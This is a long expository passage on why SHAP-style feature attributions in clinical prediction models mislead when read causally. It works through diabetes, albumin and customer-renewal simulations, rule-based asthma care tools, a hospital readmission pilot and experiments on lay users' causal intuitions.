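Glucose is a collider because both carbohydrate intake and diabetes affect it. One breakfast does not cause diabetes, and in this simulation diabetes does not change what people eat. A doctor therefore can't learn anything about the disease from carbohydrate intake alone, since 15% of patients have diabetes whatever they ate. Yet when Martin and Haufe calculated ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast appeared to lower the risk.

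Their equation shows why. Take a patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate and has a glucose level of 145. The average level is 149 in people with diabetes and 109 in people without it, so a doctor who knows only the glucose level should put the probability of diabetes at 81.2%. After that breakfast, however, the expected level is 165 with diabetes and 125 without it. The patient's 145 is exactly halfway between them, so it favours neither possibility, and the probability returns to 15%. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can come gives

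carbohydrate = ½ (15 − 15) + ½ (15 − 81.2) = −33.1 points

glucose = ½ (81.2 − 15) + ½ (15 − 15) = +33.1 points

Statisticians call carbohydrate a suppressor here because it helps the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. The −33.1 correctly describes how knowing about breakfast changes the interpretation of a glucose test, but someone who took it as health advice would eat more carbohydrate to avoid diabetes.

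### Two ways to leave a feature out

To calculate a Shapley value, software compares the model's predictions for a patient with and without a feature. But a fitted model needs a number for every input, so the software has to fill in the features it leaves out. The conditional method, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP, fills them in from patients who match this one on the remaining features. The marginal method fills them in from all patients.

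The choice matters for the invented hospital's second model. This model received both albumin and severity as inputs but used only severity, predicting 40% for severely ill patients and 5% for the others. Its average predictions for a severely ill patient with low albumin are as follows.

| What is known | Conditional method | Marginal method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 19% |
| Albumin only | 34.5% | 19% |
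| Severity only | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

The methods differ only in the second row. The conditional method averages over the patients with low albumin, most of whom are severely ill. The marginal method uses the share of severely ill patients in the whole hospital, which gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5 = 19%. The conditional method therefore gives the values from the first section, 7.7 points for albumin and 13.3 for severity. The marginal values are

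albumin = ½ (19 − 19) + ½ (40 − 40) = 0 points

severity = ½ (40 − 19) + ½ (40 − 19) = 21 points

The marginal method correctly gives albumin zero, its true effect on death, only because the hospital recorded severity. Without that record, the model has to rely on albumin, and both methods give low albumin +15.5 points. The marginal method removes only the credit that albumin gets through its correlation with another input, so any confounding that is already part of the model's formula remains.

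### Intervening on an input

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the marginal method is right in principle. Lundberg and Lee had treated it as a convenient approximation to the conditional method, and other researchers were trying to make the approximation more exact, which Janzing and colleagues thought would make SHAP worse.

Their argument separates a patient's real characteristics from the numbers that go into the program. In the patient, severe illness lowers albumin. In the program, albumin and severity are two boxes, and typing a new number into one leaves the other unchanged. The only causal fact needed is that the inputs cause the output. Setting some inputs to fixed values therefore gives

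E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where f is the model, S is the group of inputs that someone sets, and the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution among all patients. The right-hand side is the marginal average.

Their simplest example is a model with two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1, each half the time. The model outputs the first input and does not use the second. When both are 1, the conditional method gives each input an attribution of 0.25, although changing the second would not affect the output. The marginal method gives the second input zero.

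This is a convincing argument about how a program works. Janzing and colleagues state that it does not concern causal relations outside the computer. That limit is easy to miss because SHAP software calls the marginal method "interventional". An earlier version of SHAP's documentation describes it as breaking the links between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the software used it by default for tree-based models whenever the user supplied a reference dataset. A reader who sees "interventional" in a medical paper could easily think that somebody had estimated the effect of intervening on patients, when the intervention is a change to a number in the model's input.

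Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, come close to this mistake. They describe a mortality model that receives both systolic and diastolic blood pressure but uses only the systolic figure. The conditional method would still give diastolic pressure some credit, which they rightly call misleading as an account of the model. But they then say that a causal interpretation matters in medicine because doctors want to know how changing a patient's blood pressure would affect mortality. Marginal values show only how predicted mortality changes when someone edits the blood pressure entry, so they do not answer that question.

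### Impossible patients

The marginal method also has a drawback. It can combine one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic pressure and produce a patient whose diastolic pressure is higher than the systolic, which is impossible. The model was not trained on any such patient, so its prediction may be erratic. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland defended the conditional method for this reason. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither method is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the patterns in the data, but neither method is enough for choosing a treatment.

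Liu and Ungar propose grouping related features before calculating attribution values. In a model of survival fitted to an American health survey, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure (the difference between them) each ranked below an index of poverty. When the researchers combined the three into one blood pressure feature, it ranked above everything except age and gender. Grouping suits clinical decisions better because tablets rarely change only one of these pressures. The shift in rank also shows how unstable a ranking can be, since blood pressure rose several places although neither the patients nor the benefit of treating them had changed.

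Even marginal values depend on the other patients in the data. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, describe a model that adds a cholesterol measure to a blood sugar measure. A patient with zero on both gets −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, although the model weights them equally. The values differ because the average patient scores 0.5 on cholesterol and 1.5 on blood sugar. In a clinic with different averages, the two measures could rank differently for the same patient and model.

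### Telling the software what causes what

Real interventions have consequences that editing an input does not. If someone takes up smoking, their blood pressure may rise too. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include these consequences by replacing the average in the Shapley formula with

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the do now refers to the real features. Setting a feature changes whatever lies downstream of it and leaves its causes alone.

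Suppose half of all patients smoke, smoking raises systolic pressure by 10 mmHg, and a model adds half a percentage point of risk for each mmHg but does not use smoking as an input. A smoker whose pressure is 12 mmHg above average has a predicted risk 6 points above average. The marginal method attributes 0 points to smoking and 6 to pressure. The causal method averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. If smoking comes first, it raises the expected pressure to 5 mmHg above average, which adds 2.5 points, and the measured pressure adds the other 3.5. If pressure comes first, it adds all 6 points and smoking adds nothing. On average, smoking gets 1.25 points and pressure gets 4.75.

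This corrects a fault seen in the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, where smoking ranked last because the model already included blood pressure. But if quitting lowers this patient's blood pressure by 10 mmHg, the predicted risk falls by 5 points, not 1.25. The Shapley value is smaller because it compares the patient with the average of a population in which half the people smoke. It also averages over an order in which smoking is added after blood pressure and so contributes nothing. Heskes and colleagues also discuss an asymmetric version that uses only the causal order. It would give smoking the full 2.5 points, which is still half the benefit. And the drop in predicted risk is a drop in real risk only if the model's weight for blood pressure is a causal effect.

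The user has to supply the causal order. Several features can share a place in it, but the user must then say whether they are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. Heskes and colleagues prove that these assumptions can determine the whole answer. When all the features share one place, the causal values equal the marginal values if a common cause explains the correlations, and the conditional values if mutual influence does.

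In the invented hospital, a user who correctly puts severity before albumin gets 0 points for albumin and 21 for severity, while a user who believes that low albumin makes patients severely ill gets 7.7 and 13.3 from the same model and records. The second user could not detect the mistake from the output. Ter-Minassian and colleagues favour causal versions for justifying clinical decisions, but warn that these can force an explanation to fit the assumed diagram. They advise against using causal versions where medical knowledge is too limited to draw a diagram.

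### Removing the false credit for breakfast

Causal Shapley values do not fix the diabetes example. Martin and Haufe found that carbohydrate intake still gets a negative attribution, because the method explains the model's output. At a given glucose level, entering a larger breakfast lowers the predicted probability of diabetes.

Their own method, cc-Shapley, short for "causal context", explains the disease instead of the output. It keeps the usual Shapley weights but replaces the change in prediction with

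E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Y is the outcome, X_j is the feature under study, and S is the group of features already known, which Martin and Haufe call the context. They observe X_j but intervene on S. If the glucose level is only observed, a large breakfast helps to explain it and makes diabetes less likely. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so learning about breakfast doesn't change the probability of diabetes, and carbohydrate intake gets an attribution of exactly zero. Martin and Haufe prove that this holds for any feature that the causal diagram separates from the outcome.

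The table shows five methods applied to the patient with the large breakfast and the severely ill patient with low albumin. The last, Jung and colleagues' do-Shapley, intervenes on every feature, including the one under study.

| Method | Carbohydrate | Glucose | Albumin | Severity | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −33 | +33 | +7.7 | +13.3 | Good estimates of how features vary together |
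| Marginal | −39 | +39 | 0 | +21 | Sensible predictions for unrealistic patients |
| Causal Shapley | −35 | +35 | 0 | +21 | The correct causal order of the features |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +33 | +7.7 | +21 | A correct diagram that includes the outcome, with no hidden common causes |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | +21 | A correct diagram, and data that allow the effects to be estimated |

The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the prediction. The patient with the large breakfast has an average risk of diabetes, yet the two values total +33. Martin and Haufe accept this because a fair division among all the features had given carbohydrate some of the credit for glucose.

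cc-Shapley gives albumin 7.7 points even when the diagram is correct. The method removes collider bias but keeps confounding, because it observes the feature under study and a low albumin level is still evidence of severe illness. Glucose similarly keeps its +33 because it is a sign of diabetes in this simulation, so lowering it would not cure the disease.

*Null importance* (2026) gives a definition better suited to treatment, under which a feature has no causal relevance if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x. Carbohydrate, glucose and albumin all have no causal relevance in this sense in the two examples, and only do-Shapley gives all three a score of zero. Martin and Haufe consider the zero for glucose a fault of do-Shapley because they want to find features that carry information about the disease, but zero is the right answer for a doctor looking for something to treat.

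A second simulation shows how harmful the original fault could be. Here a higher body mass index (BMI) causes diabetes, raising its probability from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 18% at 30. BMI and diabetes both raise blood glucose and average blood sugar. When a model includes both measurements, ordinary Shapley values make a high BMI look protective, through the same mechanism as in the large breakfast example. The cc-Shapley values correctly link a high BMI to a higher risk of diabetes, and here that link reflects a real effect because Martin and Haufe simulated BMI without any confounder.

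Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method needs a known causal diagram, which real records may not provide, and that assuming no hidden common causes is usually an oversimplification. For 3,000 simulated linear systems, they used an algorithm that infers the diagram from the data, but it works only under particular assumptions about the form of the relationships and the noise. The method also takes a lot of computation because it requires fitting two models for each feature in each possible context, and with eight features there are 128 contexts per feature.

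### Customers who report bugs

The SHAP project's own website warns against reading SHAP plots causally. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg of Lundberg and Lee, simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Each problem in this commercial example has a medical counterpart.

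The researchers fitted an XGBoost model with eight features, of which discounts, advertising and reported bugs ranked as the most important. According to the SHAP plots, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they could compare the plots with the true effects.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
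|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None from reporting; encountering bugs lowers renewal | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising | Positive | None | Advertising follows product use and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Calls work partly through other contacts, which the model also includes |
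| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference: nothing else in the simulation affects the economy |

The data do not include the customer's need for the product, so confounding by indication makes the discount look harmful, just as it does with the blood pressure tablets in PREDICT.

Another version of SHAP would not correct the discount's attribution. The marginal and causal methods explain the model's predictions, which fall as the discount rises, and the conditional method averages those same predictions. cc-Shapley and do-Shapley would need data on the missing variable, or some other way to deal with its absence.

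Advertising is a different problem because its confounders are in the data. Product use and recent upgrades drive both advertising and renewal. XGBoost penalises complexity, so it tends to use one feature that summarises several others, and here it used advertising. The marginal method credits advertising because the model uses it, while the conditional method would credit it for the correlation even if the model did not use it. Do-Shapley could give advertising zero credit if the diagram is correct, but a more direct method can do the same.

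Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which estimates the effect of one chosen feature, here advertising. One model predicts advertising from possible confounders, such as customers' usage and upgrades, and a second predicts renewal from the same confounders. The analyst then subtracts each prediction from the actual value and checks whether the two remainders are correlated. If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than predicted should also renew more often than predicted. The test found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85).

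The same procedure correctly estimates zero in the invented hospital if the records include severity. Without severity, it has nothing to subtract, and its estimate is the full 25-point difference between low and normal albumin.

The same thing happened with the discount. Double machine learning estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for every recorded feature, because it could not adjust for need. Dillon and colleagues conclude that only some kind of randomisation would help, either from an experiment or from an unplanned situation that resembles one, such as a sharp cut-off for eligibility.

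Other contacts with the customer mediate the effect of sales calls, so dropping them from the model restores the full estimated benefit of the calls. Correlations alone do not show whether a feature is a mediator or a confounder. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for a feature when its role is unclear, because adjusting tends to hide or split real effects, whereas failing to adjust tends to create false ones. The diabetes example is an exception because adjusting for glucose creates an association where none existed.

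### Measuring the confounding

Shapley values can also help with causal questions if they divide up something other than a prediction. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use them to find out which patient characteristics distort a comparison between treated and untreated people. For any set S of recorded characteristics, they define

bias(S) = difference after adjusting for S − difference after adjusting for everything recorded

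where each difference is the average outcome with the treatment minus the average outcome without it. With no adjustment at all, this is the total bias that the recorded characteristics can explain. The Shapley formula divides that total among them.

In the invented hospital, the method can be applied with low albumin in place of the treatment. The unadjusted difference in the risk of death is 25 percentage points, and adjusting for severity reduces it to zero. The method therefore assigns severity 25 points, the amount by which the unadjusted comparison was wrong. It assigns no value to albumin, because albumin is now the variable whose effect is being studied.

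A characteristic that strongly predicts death but has no influence on who gets treated would rank high in an ordinary SHAP plot but have a ConfoundingSHAP value near zero. In a simulation with 17 characteristics, five of them confounders, ConfoundingSHAP ranked those five highest. In data from an HIV trial that assigned treatment at random, all the values were close to zero.

Brockschmidt and colleagues also examined records of intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter in the right side of the heart during their first 24 hours. A score for the severity of acute illness was among the characteristics that most distorted the comparison of deaths within 30 days. This is plausible because doctors use such catheters in sicker patients. The method gave a value close to zero to the patient's ID number, which the researchers had added as a check. A high value is a reason to record the severity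 score and adjust for it, but it does not make the score a target for treatment.

A value near zero is harder to interpret, because a characteristic can push the comparison in opposite directions in different adjustment sets, and these effects can cancel out. The method also assumes that the fully adjusted difference is correct. If the invented hospital had recorded only hair colour, and hair colour were unrelated to illness, adjusting for it would leave the 25-point difference unchanged. ConfoundingSHAP would then give a bias of zero, although the entire difference is due to confounding.

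## Asthma care and hospital readmissions: software that attaches interventions to risk factors

Some developers keep the attribution method unchanged and ask a clinician to list interventions for each risk factor in advance. The software then shows the matching suggestions beside a patient's predicted risk. Many of the suggestions are sensible because they come from medical knowledge and not from the model. But the software still uses predictive patterns to decide which patients get which suggestions, and that step needs its own evidence.

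### Rules for asthma patients

Intermountain Healthcare, the largest health system in Utah, runs a care management programme for people with asthma. Care managers phone patients regularly and help them make appointments. Such programmes can take at most about 3% of patients, so a prediction model picks the candidates. In *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, Luo, Johnson and colleagues (2020) aimed to give care managers a reason for each prediction and suggest interventions to address it.

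The software contains two models. The first, an XGBoost model with 142 features, predicts whether a patient will visit an emergency department or be hospitalized for asthma in the following year. It flags the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Among 19,256 patients from 2017, it flagged about 1,925, of whom 436 had such a visit or stay. It missed another 376 patients who did.

The second model is a large collection of if-then rules that a program extracted from earlier records. One rule is that if a patient had 12 or more emergency visits in the past year and orders for 21 or more different asthma medications, the patient will have at least one hospital visit for asthma in the next year. If a flagged patient meets these conditions, the software displays the rule as a reason for the prediction.

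Two percentages determine whether a rule is good enough to use:

confidence = P(visit next year | patient fits the rule)

commonality = P(patient fits the rule | visit next year)

Luo and colleagues required each rule to have a confidence of at least 50% and a commonality of at least 0.2%. The training data held 11,332 yearly patient records that preceded a visit, so a rule could be based on as few as 23 of them. Confidence measures how often a visit followed a combination of features, not the effect of changing one of those features.

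The program found 559,834 rules. It dropped any rule that had a shorter version whose confidence was at most 15 percentage points lower, which left 132,816. An asthma expert on the team then marked the feature values that could be positively correlated with hospital visits, and removing rules with any other value left 124,506. The same expert wrote interventions for the individual conditions in the rules, which Luo and colleagues call items. Both tasks took less than a day in total because the rules are all combinations of only 208 items. All but four of the remaining rules had at least one intervention attached, so the team calls them "actionable".

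### What it means to explain a prediction

The method explained 391 of the 436 correct predictions at Intermountain (89.7%). Zeng, Arjomandi and Luo (2022), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations*, count a prediction as explained if the method finds at least one rule that the patient fits and that agrees with the prediction. The percentage therefore measures how many patients the rules cover, and looser rules cover more of them.

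In *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results*, Luo, Nau and colleagues (2021) lowered the minimum confidence for rules to 25% at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, where hospital visits were harder to predict. Coverage was higher than at Intermountain. Up to three quarters of the past patients who fit such a rule had no hospital visit in the following year.

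| Health system | Minimum confidence | Correct predictions explained | Average number of rules per explained patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermountain Healthcare | 50% | 391 of 436 (89.7%) | 974 |
| Kaiser Permanente Southern California | 25% | 2,204 of 2,259 (97.6%) | 1,516 |
| University of Washington | 50% | 134 of 153 (87.6%) | Over 5,000 |

These percentages exclude the patients whom the model flagged wrongly. Intermountain had about 1,490 of them, more than three for each patient flagged correctly. A care manager cannot tell in advance which flags are wrong, and would see reasons and interventions for any wrongly flagged patient who fit a rule.

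The rules do not describe the prediction model either. Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*, point out that a patient gets the same explanations whichever model made the prediction. They see no harm in this, since a clinician wants to understand the patient and may not know which model the software uses. A rule can save time by summarizing a long record. One of their patients had 740 prescriptions in a year, 153 of them for asthma, and few doctors would count those by hand. But unlike SHAP values, which add up to the model's prediction, the rules have no such link to it. If two patients fit the same rule and the model flags only one of them, the software shows the rule for that patient and nothing for the other.

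Nobody can read 5,000 rules, although many of them differ by a single item. At Intermountain, the 974 rules for an average patient contained about 21 different actionable items. Zhang and Luo therefore rank the rules and show the top three. With their default weights, the score of a rule is

score = C + S − N + 50 × D + 100 × A

C is the rule's confidence, S is the logarithm of its commonality and N is its number of items, each rescaled from 0 to 1. D is 1 if none of the items has appeared in a higher-ranked rule and falls towards 0 as they repeat. A is 1 if the rule has an intervention attached and 0 otherwise.

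With these weights, a rule with an intervention always outranks a rule without one, regardless of accuracy. This made no difference at the University of Washington, because every rule there had an intervention. The score does not measure how well an intervention works, so a suggestion backed by a dozen trials counts the same as a clinician's untested idea.

### What justifies each suggestion

The attached interventions vary widely in how they relate to the item that triggers them. The first five in this table come from Intermountain and the last two from the study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

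| Item in the patient's record | Attached intervention | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more emergency visits in a year | Control strategies to avoid the need for emergency care | Restates the goal |
| 21 or more different asthma medications | Adjust prescriptions and help the patient take them as directed | Treats a presumed cause of the item |
| No outpatient visit in a year | Help the patient find a primary care provider | Changes the item itself |
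| Low health literacy in the neighbourhood | Improve access to education in the area | Beyond a care manager's reach |
| Many poor families in the neighbourhood | Living wage programmes in the area | Beyond a care manager's reach |
| Patient is Black or African American | Check access to care and the need for social work or home care | Addresses possible reasons for worse outcomes in this group |
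| Highest body mass index in the past year below 22.81 | Improve nutrition; advise on diet and exercise | Assumes that the patient has lost weight |

The asthma expert read a long list of medications as a sign of poorly controlled asthma and suggested better treatment. The expert made this causal judgement without help from the rule. Someone who took the rule literally might instead try to cut the number of drugs, just as someone who took the PREDICT calculator literally might stop blood pressure tablets.

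The suggested intervention may still be wrong for a particular patient. Some people have many asthma medications because their disease is severe, others because several doctors prescribe for them without coordinating, and others because they don't take the ones they have and keep being prescribed new ones. Each problem calls for a different response, but all these patients fit the same rule. The interpretation of the body mass index item is even weaker. Zeng and colleagues interpret it as a sign of unintentional weight loss, but it records no change in weight, and an index of 22 is within the range that doctors usually consider healthy.

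Adding a factor that no clinician would treat can also make a rule more accurate. In the University of Washington data, 51 patient records showed seven or more asthma-related emergency visits in a year, and 39 of these patients (76%) had another hospital visit the following year. A second rule also requires the patient to be single, and its confidence is 92% (34 of 37). That leaves 14 patients who were not single, of whom 5 had another visit. The numbers are small, and even if the pattern is real, it is not evidence that marriage treats asthma. Living with someone may help a patient keep up with medication, or severe illness and poverty may make it harder to find or keep a partner.

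Two of Zhang and Luo's example patients had many emergency visits and no outpatient visits. The attached interventions listed for one of them include making sure that the patient has a primary care provider and suggesting regular appointments. Both patients turned out to be homeless. Zhang and Luo present these cases as a success because the rules drew attention to a problem and a user could then arrange social support. That seems fair, but the rules showed only that these patients weren't seeing a doctor outside the emergency department. Choosing the right intervention required finding out more about the patients to learn why.

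Luo and colleagues state that care management can prevent up to 40% of future hospital visits by people with asthma, citing four earlier studies, including a randomised trial of an outreach programme for children. This evidence supports enrolling suitable patients, but it does not show that care managers achieve more when they see rule-based suggestions than when they see only the patient's name and predicted risk.

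These four studies did not test that. They all used old records and measured coverage, the number of rules and the time needed to rank them, but no care manager used the software on a patient. In 2022 Zeng and colleagues still only hoped for clinical use, after further improvement of the method. Luo and colleagues also say that the software should serve as a reminder and not replace clinical judgement. A reminder can prompt a step that a busy person would have forgotten, but that person may still miss the step if the software lists many others with it.

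### A hospital that tried it

A Mayo Clinic Health System hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, used a tool of this kind on patients to try to reduce readmissions, which are costly and bring financial penalties for American hospitals. The software, licensed from the Georgia company Jvion, predicted each patient's risk of returning within 30 days. Jvion had trained its model on data from earlier customers and adjusted it with two years of La Crosse records. Besides diagnoses, test results and medications, the model used social and economic data from outside databases, some of it matched to the patient only by postcode.

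Early every morning, the software produced a report for each high-risk patient with a risk category, the factors behind it and recommendations aimed at those factors. The 26 possible recommendations included a referral to physiotherapy, a pain management plan, closer coordination with the patient's own doctor and more education before discharge. The reports were on a separate website because the hospital could not yet build them into its record system. Staff marked high-risk patients' names with a purple dot on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting. Discharge planners also contacted the physicians every day to go through them.

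The tool went live in September 2018. The project team left out the first two months, when staff were getting used to it, and compared the next six months with the same months a year earlier. They also looked at three other hospitals in the same health system that did not use the tool.

| 30-day readmission rate | November 2017 to April 2018 | November 2018 to April 2019 | Change in percentage points |
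|---|---|---|---|
| La Crosse | 11.4% | 8.1% | −3.3 |
| Three comparison hospitals | 9.3% | 8.8% | −0.5 |
| La Crosse, patients flagged as high risk | 43% | 34% | −9 |
| La Crosse, all other patients | 5.0% | 6.1% | +1.1 |

Subtracting the change at the comparison hospitals leaves a reduction of 2.8 points, a quarter of La Crosse's original rate. This calculation, called difference in differences, assumes that La Crosse would have followed the same trend as the other hospitals without the tool.

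### How much of the fall was due to the tool?

The assumption of a common trend is doubtful because La Crosse started with a higher readmission rate than the comparison hospitals, 11.4% against 9.3%. Hospitals often start an improvement project after a bad period, and an unusually high rate tends to fall by itself. With roughly 2,500 stays in six months, chance can easily move the rate by a percentage point in either direction. A return to the comparison hospitals' level would explain much of the fall, though La Crosse ended slightly below them.

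There is also slight evidence that the decline began before the tool was introduced. Over the ten months from November 2017 to August 2018, the readmission rate at La Crosse was 10.8%. If the number of stays was about the same each month, the rate for May to August must have been roughly 9.9%. Readmissions may be less common in summer, which is why the team compared the same months in both years. The published results don't include the monthly figures that would settle this.

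The team reports a P value below 0.001 for the difference in differences, but their test treated the fall at the comparison hospitals as exact, although it too is subject to chance. Only one hospital used the tool. If something else changed there that winter, such as staffing or another improvement project, it would have affected thousands of patients at once, and having many patients in the study doesn't protect against that. The team acknowledges that it cannot rule out other projects and that a trial randomising groups of patients would give better control.

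The subgroup figures also do not agree with the overall readmission rate. During the pilot, the software flagged 611 of 2,460 stays as high risk. If 34% of those led to a readmission, that makes about 208 readmissions. The other 1,849 stays, at 6.1%, add about 113, for a total of 321, or 13% of all stays. The reported overall rate of 8.1% corresponds to only about 199 readmissions, which is fewer than the 208 from flagged stays alone.

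The earlier figures fit together much better. The team reports that the software flagged 65% of the patients who came back and left 89% of the others unflagged. With a readmission rate of 11.4%, it would flag about 17% of patients. Weighting 43% for these patients and 5.0% for the rest by group size gives about 11.5%, very close to the reported rate.

The inconsistency affects the estimated benefit. If the subgroup figures are correct, a fall of 9 points among 611 flagged stays means 55 fewer readmissions, and a rise of 1.1 points among the others means 20 more. The net reduction is 35 readmissions, or 1.4 points across the hospital, less than half the headline reduction of 3.3 points. Perhaps the team counted flagged stays and readmissions in different sets of patients, but it does not comment on the mismatch.

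A change in how many patients the software flags can also distort the comparison. If it flags a quarter of patients when it would earlier have flagged 17%, the additional patients will mostly be at lower risk, so the readmission rate among flagged patients will fall even if nobody receives better care. The rate among unflagged patients should also fall, because the riskiest of them have moved to the flagged group. That rate rose instead, so the change in flagging cannot be the only explanation.

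### Flags, meetings and recommendations

Even if the tool reduced readmissions, the study design cannot show which part helped, because patients flagged by the software got a purple dot, a discussion among staff from several professions and a list of recommendations at the same time. The team mainly credits the flags, which identified the patients to discuss.

The reason given is feedback from staff, who found many of the recommendations inappropriate, not useful or too general, and noticed that very different patients often got the same ones. For most patients, the recommendations amounted to a standard checklist. This feedback is anecdotal, but if nearly everyone gets the same list, attaching interventions to individual risk factors has little influence on care. A standard checklist may still do good, but a hospital doesn't need software to provide one.

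Staff at three outpatient clinics had a similar experience with a different tool that identified people with diabetes who were likely to have poor blood sugar control and recommended interventions. In *A lesson in implementation*, Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020) surveyed the staff before and after the tool was introduced.

| Survey of clinic staff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completed surveys | 45 | 38 |
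| Favourable answers on whether care was well coordinated | 11 | 21 |
| Unfavourable answers on the same question | 14 | 3 |

However, only 14% of users would recommend the tool. They most liked that it got the team talking about patients' needs, and least liked the quality of the recommended interventions. The survey was small and voluntary, and it measured opinions rather than blood sugar. Still, its results are consistent with the impression from La Crosse that a flag can start a useful conversation even when the accompanying advice is poor.

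A trial could separate the effects of these components. Staff on some wards would see only which patients are at high risk, others would also see the risk factors, and others would get the recommendations as well. If readmissions fell equally in all three groups, the hospital could drop the risk factors and recommendations and show staff only which patients are at high risk. The hospital would still need a model of treatment benefit to learn whether those at highest risk gain the most from extra attention.

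### Prototypes from 2026

Newer software makes the same connection using SHAP. In *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that combines brain scans, walking tests, memory tests and biomarkers from blood and spinal fluid. It sorts people into four groups: those with normal cognition; those with subjective cognitive decline, who feel that their memory is getting worse but do normally on tests; those with motoric cognitive risk syndrome, who also feel that their memory is getting worse and walk slowly; and those who progress to cognitive impairment or dementia.

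The software then uses the predicted group and the person's five highest-ranked features to look up recommendations in a table. For example, if the probability of motoric cognitive risk syndrome is above 60% and walking speed is among the top features, it suggests aerobic and strength exercise, plus training that combines movement and mental tasks. A doctor can override the suggestion.

Wang and colleagues are unusually clear that a high SHAP value shows only that a feature helps the model tell risk levels apart, and that a high rank alone is not a sufficient reason to intervene. They base their recommendations on clinical guidelines and on studies of exercise, cognitive training and similar programmes. These are the right sources of justification, but relying on them leaves the ranking without a clear purpose. If trials show that exercise helps people who walk slowly, such a person should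 get the recommendation whether walking speed ranks second or eighth, and a high rank would not justify it without that evidence.

Walking speed had the largest average SHAP value of any feature, partly because slow walking is one of the criteria doctors use to define motoric cognitive risk syndrome. Any model that assigns this label correctly has to rely heavily on walking speed.

Wang and colleagues found that the software's recommendations matched clinicians' decisions in past cases 86.3% of the time. Agreement would be expected if both follow the same guidelines, and it does not show that patients benefit. Wang and colleagues call the module a prototype without clinical validation, and they expect a study of outcomes in 120 people to finish in 2027.

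Other software states the feature and the intervention in one sentence. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a system that checks heart disease models for fairness before release and stores explanations with them. One explanation states that reducing serum cholesterol by 40 mg/dL lowers the predicted risk. Hossain and colleagues present such counterfactual statements as a way to make the model's output "actionable".

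A cardiologist would probably find the sentence convincing, because statin trials found a clear benefit from lowering LDL cholesterol by 40 mg/dL (about 1 mmol/L). But that knowledge comes from the trials, and the model would produce a sentence of the same form for any feature its output depends on.

The model also estimates something different from what the trials measured. Hossain and colleagues trained it mainly on the Cleveland heart disease data, which contain 303 patient records from the 1980s. The recorded outcome is whether an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries found a serious narrowing, so the model estimates whether a patient already has heart disease. Lowering a patient's cholesterol may well prevent a heart attack years later, but it will not change what the X-ray shows today. Entering a lower cholesterol value only describes a different patient, one who was less likely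 to have narrowed arteries.

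## Experiments on what clinicians and patients conclude from explanations

A statement that lower cholesterol would reduce a patient's predicted risk describes how a model behaves, but readers may easily mistake it for medical advice. Several research groups have tested how people respond to such statements. Some measured beliefs about causes and some recorded treatment choices, but many asked only whether people trusted or liked the explanation. Trust is easier to measure than causal beliefs or treatment choices, but it is less informative about what will happen to a patient.

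### Advice for a friend who wants a raise

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 lay people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Everyone considered the same nine factors, such as having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and wearing expensive clothes. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

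Participants gave each factor two ratings from 0 to 100. For the office plant, they rated how far they expected people with plants to earn more, which measures belief in the plant as a predictor. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom buy a plant in the hope of raising his salary, which Tešić and Hahn used as their measure of causal belief. The counterfactuals raised recommendations above the level in both other groups (P < 0.001), but did not significantly raise expectations above the level in the group that saw only the prediction (P = 0.36).

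The effect was small and accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It was not significant for education and type of employer, which most people already thought could raise a salary.

A second experiment with 271 people tested a remedy. Half of them also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and saw a reminder before the questions. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations did not show which factors cause a higher salary. The counterfactuals again raised the recommendations, and the note brought them down (P = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. That level was still higher than among people who had heard nothing about AI (P = 0.02), so the note may not have removed all the system's influence.

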